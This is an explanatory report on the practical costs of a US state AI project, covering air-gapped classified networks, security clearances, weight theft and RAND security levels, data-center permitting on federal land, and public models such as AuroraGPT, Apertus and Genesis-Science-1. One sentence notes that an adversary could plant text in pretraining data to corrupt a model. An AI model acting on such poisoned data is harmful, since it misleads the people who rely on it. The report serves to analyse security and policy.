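An engineer who leaves a private lab for a top-secret AI project works in a room that security officials have accredited, meaning its walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing meet a government standard. They leave their phone and smartwatch outside. Any new room or data center for the project has to meet the same standard before anyone can do secret work there.

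At a private lab, an engineer can install software with one command, which downloads it and any other packages it needs from a public server. An air-gapped network has no connection to that server, so the engineer has to file a request. Someone then downloads the package on an ordinary computer, scans it for malicious code, and carries it in on a disc or sends it through a one-way link. If the package turns out to need a newer version of another one, the engineer has to file a second request. A well-run project would keep copies of the most popular software inside the network, which would solve most of the problem for routine work but help less with newly released tools.

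Faults also take longer to fix on an air-gapped system. A chip supplier's specialist would normally log in remotely, read the error messages and try a fix. Without remote access, the specialist has to travel to the site or work from a description. The error messages may contain secrets, so a security officer has to check them before they leave the building. A storage drive that has held classified data generally can't go back to the manufacturer for repair.

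The whole system also needs an "authorization to operate", a senior official's formal acceptance of its security risks. Small updates can be made under an existing authorization, but a significant change may need a fresh assessment. A lab that changes its training software every day would have to agree in advance which changes counted as small. Otherwise its engineers would spend much of their time explaining the code to security staff.

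Officials know about these problems. Hegseth's memo lists authorizations among the obstacles to remove and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. In an October 2026 memo, the Pentagon blamed "dysfunction" in the department on outdated classification procedures and started a trial of AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

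### Running a model and training one

Most of these steps slow a finished model only when it first arrives. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a fixed set of files. Engineers carry them in, install the software that runs them, test the system and leave it largely alone until the next version. Microsoft deliberately kept its GPT-4 static, so that it could read secret files but not learn from them. Its users therefore didn't need a supply of new data or a team of researchers. The longest delays come from preparing the site, getting the authorization and finding enough chips. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Harper's conference audience in September 2026 that the shortage of computing capacity scared him.

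Training a new model requires much more traffic across the boundary, though not at every stage. A large pretraining run is relatively easy to isolate. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 60 terabytes of text and fits on a few hard drives. Inspecting the text is harder, because no team could read that much. The project would have to rely on automatic scans and accept some risk that an enemy had planted text to corrupt the model.

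A training run needs steady repairs. Meta's engineers reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted nearly all the jobs without much human help, but technicians still had to replace the broken parts. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 interruptions a day. In a classified facility, every technician who touched the machines would need a clearance or an escort.

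An air gap would probably delay the small experiments before a big training run the most, because each one may need different software or data from outside. Labs now also improve models after the big run by training them on tasks such as browsing websites and repairing software, so an isolated project would also need realistic copies of those websites and programs inside its own network.

A government project would also need strong AI agents inside its classified network. Unless it had already built the best ones itself, it would have to get them from private labs, with the delays described above.

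A project could avoid some of this by doing its early research outside the air gap with small models and bringing in only the methods that worked. Strategic Computing did something similar when developers without clearances improved a Navy system using made-up data. But the methods are a large part of what a rival would want to steal, and this arrangement protects them less well than it protects the final model.

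### A simple estimate

If 30% of a project's work, measured in time, took three times as long on a classified system and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would take 0.7 + (0.3 × 3) = 1.6 times as long. A year's work would take a little over 19 months.

The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Share of the work affected | Takes twice as long | Takes three times as long | Takes ten times as long |
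|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.45 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.4 |

Running a finished model probably belongs in the top row, since few of the steps recur. Research belongs in a lower row. If work takes 1.6 times as long, the project would complete seven and a half months' work in its first year, leaving it four and a half months behind a private lab that started at the same point. The best free models trail the frontier by about the same amount.

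This estimate of the delay may be too high because people can do other work while they wait for a package, but it may also be too low. If trying an odd idea requires a form and a three-day wait, some researchers won't bother, and the estimate can't include the ideas they never tried. It also leaves out time spent waiting for permission to start work.

### Clearance times

For a top-secret clearance, investigators check an applicant's records and interview people who know them. Another official then decides whether the risks are acceptable. Some programs also require a lie-detector test.

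The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most federal background investigations, reported in early 2025 that top-secret clearances took about eight months on average and secret clearances took between four and five. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases, as does the 60-day average that a 2004 law set as a target.

The backlog reached about 725,000 cases in 2018, fell to around 200,000 in 2020, and was back up to about 290,000 in late 2024. By the summer of 2025 the agency had cut it by roughly a quarter. A project that started hiring in 2027 might face a shorter or longer wait.

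The main reform of the clearance process, Trusted Workforce 2.0, dates from 2018. Its biggest success has been continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check clearance holders against criminal, financial and other records. This has replaced full reinvestigations every five or ten years and frees investigators to work on new applicants. Work on the computer system meant to support the whole process has gone badly. The Defense Department planned to finish it in 2019, but by 2025 officials did not expect to do so before late 2027.

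An AI project with the president's support could avoid most of the clearance backlog. Its first 500 researchers would be a tiny share of pending cases, and officials could process them first. Agencies can also grant interim clearances, and new employees can do unclassified work while they wait. Without these measures, if 100 new researchers each waited eight months, the project would lose 67 person-years of work that private labs would not lose. Some applicants would also take other jobs during the wait.

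### Citizenship

Priority in clearance processing doesn't help a researcher who isn't a US citizen. Agencies can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access to secret information, but not to top-secret information.

The citizenship rule would exclude many of the people who build frontier AI. MacroPolo, a former think tank, studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Of the top researchers in that group who worked at American institutions, 37% had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States and 38% in China. Those figures overstate the problem because many of the foreign graduates have since become citizens. A naturalized citizen can get a clearance, but investigators may take longer to vet someone with parents in China, and may reject some people who would never have spied.

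How much clearance rules would slow a project depends on whom they exclude. If the project lost a random third of its candidates, it could hire others who were nearly as good. But if four people had developed a particular training method and two of them were Chinese citizens, the project might spend months rediscovering what those two knew. The Manhattan Project admitted foreign scientists despite its compartmentalization. Britain's AI institute also hires foreigners for technical work, but it has no secret model of its own to protect.

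Nationality rules can also affect private labs. A headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* describes Anthropic shutting down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026 as the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to them. If Washington also applied such rules to the labs' own staff, the state project would fall behind the labs more slowly, but only because they had slowed down too.

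### The case for accepting the delay

The best reason to accept these burdens is that someone may steal the model, since weights that are very expensive to train can be copied for almost nothing. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, set out five security levels. Each is defined by the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

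| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's level 5 is meant to withstand an attack by about a thousand experts with years to prepare and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND didn't think a lab could reach this level quickly or without help from the national security agencies. It recommended, among other measures, keeping fewer copies of the weights, tightly limiting access to them, and putting the most sensitive systems on isolated networks.

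Air-gapping the entire lab would slow research considerably, but it may not be necessary to protect the weights. The weights are very large files, which makes them harder to steal. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed in 2024 that labs limit how much data can leave the building where they keep the weights. If the outgoing link carries one megabit a second, a thief who used all of it would need about 93 days to extract a one-terabyte model. Software and data could still come in at full speed.

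A good idea for training a model may fit in one paragraph, and no limit on outgoing data will stop a researcher from remembering it. Protecting ideas as well as weights requires vetting, separate teams and controls on what people can tell each other. These measures would slow research the most. Estimates of how much level 5 would slow research are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify what the lab is protecting. In the table of made-up delays, limits on outgoing data might belong in the top row and full secrecy about methods in one of the others.

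Even a large delay from an air gap could be worth it if the air gap prevents theft. Suppose an American project needs 12 months to build a certain system, and a Chinese one would need 24 on its own. If Chinese spies steal the American model on the day it is finished, the American lead is zero. If an air gap prevents the theft but slows the Americans to 19 months, they keep a lead of about five months.

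That calculation assumes that spies would succeed without the air gap and fail with it. Neither is certain, as the Soviet agents at Los Alamos showed. The air gap would also give the government no advantage over private labs that adopted the same security. Still, a state project could be slower than today's labs because it was better protected against spies, and a comparison of speed alone would miss that benefit.

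### The NSA and the cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A small team that coordinated closely with the agency was to do any further work, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The labs had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet.

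VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the private discussions back to the summer. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than they expected. The labs hadn't broken modern encryption but thought they might with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab had paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA later disputed such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI.

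In their joint statement of December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had restricted access to the findings and would withhold their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They could decide for themselves which employees needed to know, without waiting eight months for clearances or excluding foreign staff. If the work moved to a classified government laboratory, many of the people who made the discoveries might not be able to move with it.

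A small team also has fewer people to spot mistakes. Outside cryptographers normally test a new attack by trying to reproduce it, which they can't do if they aren't allowed to see it. The government may think losing this check is worthwhile in this case, since it apparently aimed to keep dangerous results from spreading. A secret AGI project would place similar limits on all of its research while trying to go as fast as possible.

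The secrecy may not last long either. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The labs made these findings with general-purpose AI models, so another company with an equally good model could apply it to the same mathematics without stealing anything.

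## AI data centers on federal land: environmental review and permits

Any state AI project would need a site for its computers and enough electricity to run them. The Energy Department owns large guarded sites, many of them left over from the nuclear weapons program. Since April 2025 it has been trying to get private companies to build AI data centers there. The companies would own and pay for the data centers, so this is not a government-run project, and it is separate from the supercomputers the department's laboratories run. But a state project could use the same land and would need many of the same permits.

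### From sixteen sites to one in Ohio

In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 possible sites for AI data centers. The sites offered existing energy infrastructure and faster permits for new power plants, according to GAIN's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*. The department's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* set targets of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operating by the end of 2027.

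On July 24, 2025, the Department of Energy chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and said it could pick private partners by the end of the year (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025)). It invited proposals that autumn, and the legal news site Mondaq lists the deadlines. The Idaho terms, which were typical, required applicants to pay for, build and eventually dismantle everything, and to arrange their own grid connections, according to the department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025).

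| Site | Proposals due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | November 7, 2025 | The department expected to choose by December 19, 2025, but appears not to have named a developer |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | December 1, 2025 | The department has turned down the proposals for now |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | December 6, 2025 | Lease talks with Amentum, an engineering contractor, announced July 20, 2026 |
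| Paducah, Kentucky | January 30, 2026 | Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop the site, announced July 29, 2026 |

The Idaho date comes from a second Mondaq summary. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, says that the selection of Amentum at Savannah River is not a final award and that the project still needs permits (NNSA, 2026). *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now* (Pounds) reports that the department rejected the Tennessee bids because it wanted to concentrate on signing leases in Kentucky and Ohio, and that it gave no other reason.

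The Ohio project wasn't one of the four but is the furthest along. Officials broke ground on March 20, 2026, at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which once enriched uranium. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, plans a data center complex there that would use 10 gigawatts, enough for about 7.5 million homes. OpenAI intends to lease most of the campus (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The construction plan covers six years (Shillcock, 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*).

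Much of this project may not be on federal land. SB Energy's first permit application covered more than 1,000 acres of private property next to the old plant. Forster (2026) reports in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* that SB Energy had cut the area to less than 500 acres by November. Grading was starting on a small part of the site, and the company expected to start building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year and open it in phases from 2028.

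No data center was running at any of the five sites by late 2026. In Kentucky, almost 16 months passed between the first call for information and the choice of a developer, nearly four times as long as xAI says it took to build its first cluster in Memphis. The department spent that time choosing sites, writing requests and comparing bids, much as the Pentagon did with its cloud contract, even though the department was offering leases and the companies were providing the money.

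### When the government has to study a project

NEPA, the law that requires federal environmental reviews, applies only to "major federal actions". Leasing federal land for a data center, paying for most of the data center, or issuing certain permits for it can count as one.

Environmental review has three levels. For a categorical exclusion, an official confirms that the project belongs to a class of actions, such as routine repairs, that normally do little harm. An environmental assessment is a shorter study of whether the effects could be significant. If the agency finds that they won't be, the project can go ahead. Otherwise the agency prepares a full environmental impact statement, which compares the plan with alternatives and describes the effects of each. Agencies usually publish a draft of the statement for comment, then a final version, and then a formal decision.

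| Level | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Usually a day or two at the Energy Department |
| Environmental assessment | About 13 months on average at the Energy Department in the decade to 2012 |
| Environmental impact statement | A median of a little over two years for those finished in 2024 |

The first two figures come from a 2014 GAO report and are old because the government has never kept good records of its smaller reviews. The third comes from the White House's environmental council and doesn't count preparation before a review formally starts. In 2023 Congress set limits of one year for an assessment and two for a full statement, though agencies can extend them. GAO also cited an estimate that about 95% of reviews are exclusions and fewer than 1% are full statements, but a gigawatt data center with its own gas plant is a likely candidate for a full statement.

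The Ohio project shows that a private site can also need a federal review. SB Energy needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill in or disturb streams and wetlands, so the Corps is preparing an environmental assessment. The Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), an official tracker, first listed the project on June 11, 2026. Two of the project's four federal reviews and permits were complete by the autumn, and the tracker listed January 29, 2027, as the expected end date. The process would then take under eight months from the first listing, which is faster than the older averages.

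### The other permits

Most of the other permits apply to private builders too.

| Requirement | Who decides | Does it apply to a private site? |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | Usually a state or local agency | Yes |
| Permit to fill streams or wetlands | Army Corps, with certification from the state | Yes |
| Review of historic and cultural sites | The federal agency involved, after consulting state and tribal officials | Only if there is federal land, money or a permit |
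| Consultation on endangered species | The federal agency and a wildlife service | Only if there is federal land, money or a permit |
| Grid connection | The utility or grid operator, sometimes with state approval | Yes |
| Zoning | The city or county | Yes, but it seldom binds the federal government |

A government that abolished its own environmental reviews would therefore still need air and water permits and have to wait for electricity. State officials control several of these steps. For instance, the Kentucky project's power agreement needs approval from the state's utility regulator, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

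### What the reforms change

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to overturn a NEPA review. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway meant to carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the government for not studying the additional drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The justices ruled that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should defer to its judgment about how much detail is enough. An agency building a data center could probably leave out the gas wells that would supply its power plant, but it would still have to study the plant if the plant was part of the project. The ruling mainly reduces agencies' risk of losing in court, which should let them write shorter studies, but it does not directly shorten any step.

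President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permitting covers projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It told agencies to find or create exclusions from environmental review for these projects and to offer suitable federal land. It also presumes that a federal loan or grant of less than half a project's cost doesn't make the project a major federal action. That presumption helps subsidized private companies, but it wouldn't help a government-run data center, which would be entirely federal.

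The order also points large data centers toward FAST-41, a fast-track program Congress created in 2015. Each project in the program gets a public timetable for its federal permits, and the Permitting Council presses agencies to keep to it. The program coordinates reviews but doesn't waive them. The Ohio project was the first in the program's computing category, according to the council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). In September the council's director extended the deadlines for the Ohio assessment and the Corps permit at the Corps's request.

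Agencies have also rewritten their procedures. In early 2025 the White House's environmental council withdrew the rules that had governed NEPA reviews across the government since the 1970s. That summer the Energy Department moved most of its procedures into guidance, which it can change without a formal rulemaking. These changes give a sponsoring agency much more freedom to shorten its reviews, but they have also caused delay. In a May 2026 notice in a local newspaper, Harvard Press' *Legal Notice* (2026), the Army blamed late environmental assessments partly on the withdrawal of the old rules, and also cited staff cuts and the 2025 shutdown.

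Congress has found it harder to agree. Neither party was fully satisfied with the 2023 changes, according to the American Public Power Association's *Streamlining Energy Infrastructure Permitting Issue Brief*. A bill by Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso passed a Senate committee in 2024 but never became law. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would narrow what counts as a major federal action and give opponents 150 days to sue, instead of the six years they generally have now. Days later the administration halted five offshore wind projects and Senate Democrats suspended their talks on permitting, so the bill entered 2026 without a deal in the Senate. Its time limit on lawsuits would help a federal sponsor more than most of the executive changes, because a later president can reverse those.

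### Memphis in four months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided most of this in 2024. It put its first large cluster in an empty appliance factory in Memphis, so it already had a building. The site was private and used no federal money, and no NEPA review held it up. xAI was training models there by September, about three months after the public announcement.

At first, the local utility could supply only a small part of the power the computers needed. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines brought in on trailers. By the spring of 2025, environmental groups had counted 35 of them, none with an air permit. The county health department treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The groups replied that federal law had no such exemption for turbines of this size, and in June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it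 would sue. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. The dispute then spread to Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI had brought in more turbines for its next data center.

Waiting for the permit before running any turbines would have delayed xAI by up to ten months. The delay would probably have been shorter, because xAI didn't apply until January 2025 and might have had an answer sooner if it had applied earlier. Still, the disputes didn't take away the computing time xAI had already gained.

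The risk fell on the neighbors, who live in a mostly Black part of the city with a long history of industrial pollution. City-funded tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not include ozone, one of the area's main problems.

A federal agency would find it hard to copy the approach of running dozens of turbines under a disputed reading of the law. Its officials could expect an inspector general's report and a hearing, and citizens can sue federal agencies under the Clean Air Act much as they can sue companies.

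### Review, power or construction?

Shortening a review speeds up a project only if nothing else would delay it as long. Suppose a site needs a year of review followed by 18 months of construction, while its power supply takes four years from the start. The data center opens after four years, with or without the review. If the site already has power, the data center opens after 30 months, and abolishing the review would cut that to 18.

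The large federal projects look more like the first case. At Paducah, the energy company NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031. Savannah River would start on gas and move to nuclear power. Makers of large turbines already have years of orders to fill. Federal permitting for the Ohio campus should take about eight months, while building the full campus is supposed to take six years.

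Memphis is closer to the second case. The building was already standing and turbines were available to rent, so the air permit would have been one of the slowest steps. A state project in a hurry might likewise put its computers in an existing government building with a strong grid connection. It would then gain more from quick permits than a new ten-gigawatt campus would. The two tracks can also overlap, since a new power plant on federal land may need its own review before construction.

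### Can the state get around local opposition?

Private data center builders increasingly need the consent of local voters who oppose their projects. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). These votes aren't a representative sample of the country, because people organize ballot measures mostly where opposition is already strong. But a company that loses a vote may have to start again somewhere else.

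The federal government can often ignore such votes on its own land, because local zoning doesn't normally bind it. The administration turned to federal sites partly to get past local opposition, according to a press report that SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) summarizes. This advantage is weaker when a private company holds the lease. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that California could require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest.

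A president can also exempt federal facilities from some pollution laws for a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. In 1995 President Clinton used a similar power to prevent the disclosure of secrets under hazardous-waste laws at the Air Force's base at Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. A secret government AI laboratory could plausibly qualify for such an exemption, but a company renting land from the Energy Department probably could not. NEPA has no general exemption of this kind, but Congress can exempt projects itself, as it did in 2024 for many of the chip factories it was subsidizing.

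These powers give the state a much stronger legal position than a private builder has, but its land is less suitable than it sounds. The Paducah cleanup is expected to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). One of the two parcels offered at Oak Ridge included 83 acres of a national historical park, on the site of the Manhattan Project's gaseous diffusion plant. Two nearby Tennessee counties have passed two-year moratoriums on data centers. The moratoriums don't cover the city of Oak Ridge, but a federal project would still depend on its neighbors for roads, water and workers.

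### What reviewers found in Ohio

The Ohio project has already changed because of its reviews. In September a federal document said that the Army Corps permit would be late because SB Energy had redrawn the project to avoid a cultural site, which greatly reduced the harm to sensitive places. The company told Forster that it had several reasons for dropping the land, including keeping the rest in one piece. Protecting those places seems worth a delay of a few months on a campus that will take six years to build, especially since grading could begin elsewhere in the meantime.

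The second problem, contaminated groundwater, could have been more serious. The groundwater under the old uranium plant contains trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent that causes cancer. On November 20 the state's environmental agency warned SB Energy that pumping groundwater nearby could draw the contamination off the federal site (Salley 2026, *Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site*). Four days later the Energy Department wrote that its air monitors and six of its monitoring wells were now on land the developer had bought, and that it needed permission to keep them there. It is much less expensive to learn about such problems before pumping starts. The warning came through a state water permit, so a project that avoided NEPA review would still have received it if it needed that permit.

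Review may also prevent lawsuits, or at least help the government win them. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, found in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) that agencies won about 80% of NEPA cases in appeals courts from 2013 to 2022. But the cases took an average of 4.2 years from the permit to the final ruling. The delay to construction is usually shorter, because a sponsor can often build during a lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop. The main risk is that a judge does so halfway through construction, when the chips are already on order and losing value. Eight months is fairly little time to spend on a careful assessment that reduces that risk, but after *Seven County* an agency can probably get much of the same protection from a shorter one.

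## Language models trained by public institutions: AuroraGPT, Apertus and Genesis-Science-1

Public institutions have trained language models, though none came near the frontier. These models are the most direct evidence of how quickly a state can develop them, because their engineers faced many of the same problems as engineers at private labs.

### AuroraGPT

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is one of the Energy Department's contractor-operated laboratories. In late 2023 its researchers were starting to train a science model on their new supercomputer, Aurora, and wanted it to have a trillion parameters (weights). TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that they could use only 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes (separate computers) at first, and that training could take months. In Business Wire's *New international consortium formed to create trustworthy and reliable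 generative AI models* (2023), Argonne and its partners warned that a state-of-the-art model of this size would need months of dedicated time on the largest machines.

In March 2024 the AuroraGPT team planned to train models of 1.5, 7, 13, 70 and 200 billion parameters, then one of one trillion, according to slides by Foster (2024), one of the project's leaders. The final phase was due in 2025 and 2026. By December 2025 the team had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion, according to *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025). Meta had released a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens in July 2023.

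Foreman, who helps lead the training, calls the work "incredibly difficult in practice". Aurora's hardware and software were new, and the standard training programs had little built-in support for its Intel chips. The network and the whole system could become unstable in very large runs. Other users' jobs slowed the shared file system.

One delay came from the program that sets the order in which a model trains on text from different collections. It ran on a single device and took about an hour to prepare 2 trillion tokens, so engineers debugging the data system had to wait that long between attempts. They rewrote it to run on many devices at once, which cut the time to two minutes. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* also reports that they had to resize the inner layers of Meta's Llama 3 design to suit Aurora's chips.

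Since May 2026, researchers across the country have been able to use AuroraGPT through an Argonne service that also offers free models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026).

### A late machine with unusual chips

The Energy Department announced Aurora in 2015 and expected it in 2018. Intel then dropped the chip it had planned to use, and the department ordered a much faster machine for 2021. Engineers finished installing the hardware in mid-2023. Argonne limited Aurora to selected scientists until January 2025, when it opened the machine to all researchers, according to All About Industries' *Supercomputer Aurora is now available for all researchers*. The AuroraGPT team had early access, so it did not have to wait until 2025, but other engineers were still trying to make the machine reliable while the team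 used it.

Argonne chose Intel chips years before ChatGPT was released, for a machine that would mostly run scientific simulations. Private labs mostly bought Nvidia chips, which the standard training software already supported.

Early announcements made Aurora sound further along than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Intel details supercomputing milestones, upcoming AI chips at SC23* (November 2023) reported that researchers had run four models of a trillion parameters each on it at once. This showed that Aurora could run models of that size, but training even one of them properly would have taken months.

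An Intel team showed in 2026 that Aurora can train large models efficiently (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*). The team trained several mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts. Each token goes to only a few experts, which saves a lot of computing. The largest model had 220 billion parameters but used only 10 billion for any one token.

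The team increased the number of GPU tiles (two per AI chip) working on this model from 384 to 12,288, about a tenth of Aurora. Efficiency stayed at about 90%, so 32 times as many tiles did about 29 times as much work. That efficiency is measured against Aurora's own speed on 384 tiles, so it doesn't show how close the chips came to their top speed or how they compare with Nvidia's.

The engineers wrote their own code for the model's experts, which contributed to speedups of up to 71%. They also kept spare nodes ready to replace any that failed, and always had two saved copies of the model in case the system crashed while saving one.

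They trained their three largest models on only 100 billion tokens each, because they only wanted to show that it could be done. But they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, and it averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests, against 68.5% for OLMoE, a similar model that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Argonne's machine was therefore good enough for serious training by 2026, at least when the chip manufacturer's engineers wrote the software.

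### Apertus

The Swiss model Apertus got much further. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. The project used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in the centre's supercomputer, Alps, at a time.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how Apertus was trained. Preparation began in 2024, and pretraining ran from March to early August 2025. The 70-billion-parameter model took about three months of that time and over 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The core of the project took about eight months.

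Early runs were unstable, and the causes were mostly in the layers of software between the model and the machine.

| What went wrong | Cause | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| Training speed varied from run to run | Other users' jobs competed for the same storage | Moved the training data to faster solid-state drives |
| Communication slowed down in large runs | Urgent control messages got stuck in ordinary network traffic | Fixed the network software with the manufacturers |
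| Nodes crashed during long runs | A Linux bug, fixed in 2022 but still present in the version approved for Alps | Built the correction into Nvidia's driver |
| Chips ran out of memory | Copies of old files stayed in the chips' memory | Cleared them and checked each node before a run |
| Large jobs almost always crashed at the start | A faulty piece of Nvidia software | Substituted a newer version |
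| One part of the model's design wouldn't run | It was incompatible with a standard compiler | Wrote custom code, then made it about 20% faster |

A private lab could have run into most of these problems, but the storage problem was partly a result of sharing the machine with other scientists. The Apertus team's text preparation also put a heavy load on the storage, making it less available to everyone else. When people on the system checked which websites had opted out of AI training, they sent so many requests that internet providers mistook them for an attack. The providers could have blocked the whole centre, cutting off unrelated research.

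A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling system, and the centre was busy with work connected with a supercomputing prize. But because the machine was shared, the centre was able to move chips temporarily from other uses to Apertus to help meet the release deadline.

After the repairs, each chip processed about 723 tokens a second, and the system kept about 80% of its efficiency at 4,096 chips. At that speed, training Apertus on its roughly 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours. It actually took over 6 million, so the crashes and slow runs seem to have wasted fairly little computing time, though they took up a lot of the engineers' time.

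Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, brought new problems. One program gave each copy of the model on a node a random port number (an address for exchanging data), and two copies sometimes got the same one. This happened in about 0.6% of small runs but about 78% of runs on 256 nodes. Building a new version of the software environment could take eight to ten hours, so engineers might test only one or two changes a day. They later automated much of this work.

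### Apertus and private models

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, is a good comparison for the Swiss model because it has the same number of parameters and was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Meta reported using 6.4 million GPU-hours on Nvidia chips of the same generation. The Swiss team therefore used its chips about as efficiently as Meta had, though it did so more than a year later and could learn from Meta's published experience.

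Apertus also scored close to private companies' free models on basic language tests. Its developers reported an average of 67.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version before fine-tuning, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming. Both rivals came out in 2024, so Apertus had roughly caught up on the easier tests with models about a year old. OpenAI had released GPT-5, a far more capable model, a month before Apertus came out.

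The gap in computing power was much larger. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. For Apertus, that is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Developer | Released or reported | Approximate training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, 7 billion parameters | Argonne | December 2025 | 8 × 10²² |
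| Apertus, 70 billion | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Meta | April 2024 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Meta | July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (Epoch AI's estimate) |

By these estimates, xAI used about eighty times as much computing on Grok 4 as the Swiss did on Apertus, and thousands of times as much as Argonne did on its 7-billion-parameter model. A 100,000-chip cluster, the size of xAI's first in Memphis, could supply Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours in two and a half days.

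### Why a startup is training the Energy Department's model

On July 22, 2026, the Energy Department and Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup, announced Genesis-Science-1, an open model for scientific research. It is part of the Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up science with AI. The model is supposed to have about a trillion parameters, the size Argonne had planned in 2023.

Arcee, a startup, will do nearly all the work of building Genesis-Science-1. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the computing power and will train the model and build the software around it. Government scientists will choose the problems, supply data and test environments, and judge the results. The department is relying on Arcee for computing power even though it owns three of the world's fastest supercomputers.

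The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* attributes the choice of Arcee to the company's experience. In six months, Arcee had progressed through increasingly large training runs to Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The department expects this experience to let Arcee deliver on an "accelerated schedule". It also wants an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so that its laboratories can adapt it, run it on their own machines and keep the same version for years.

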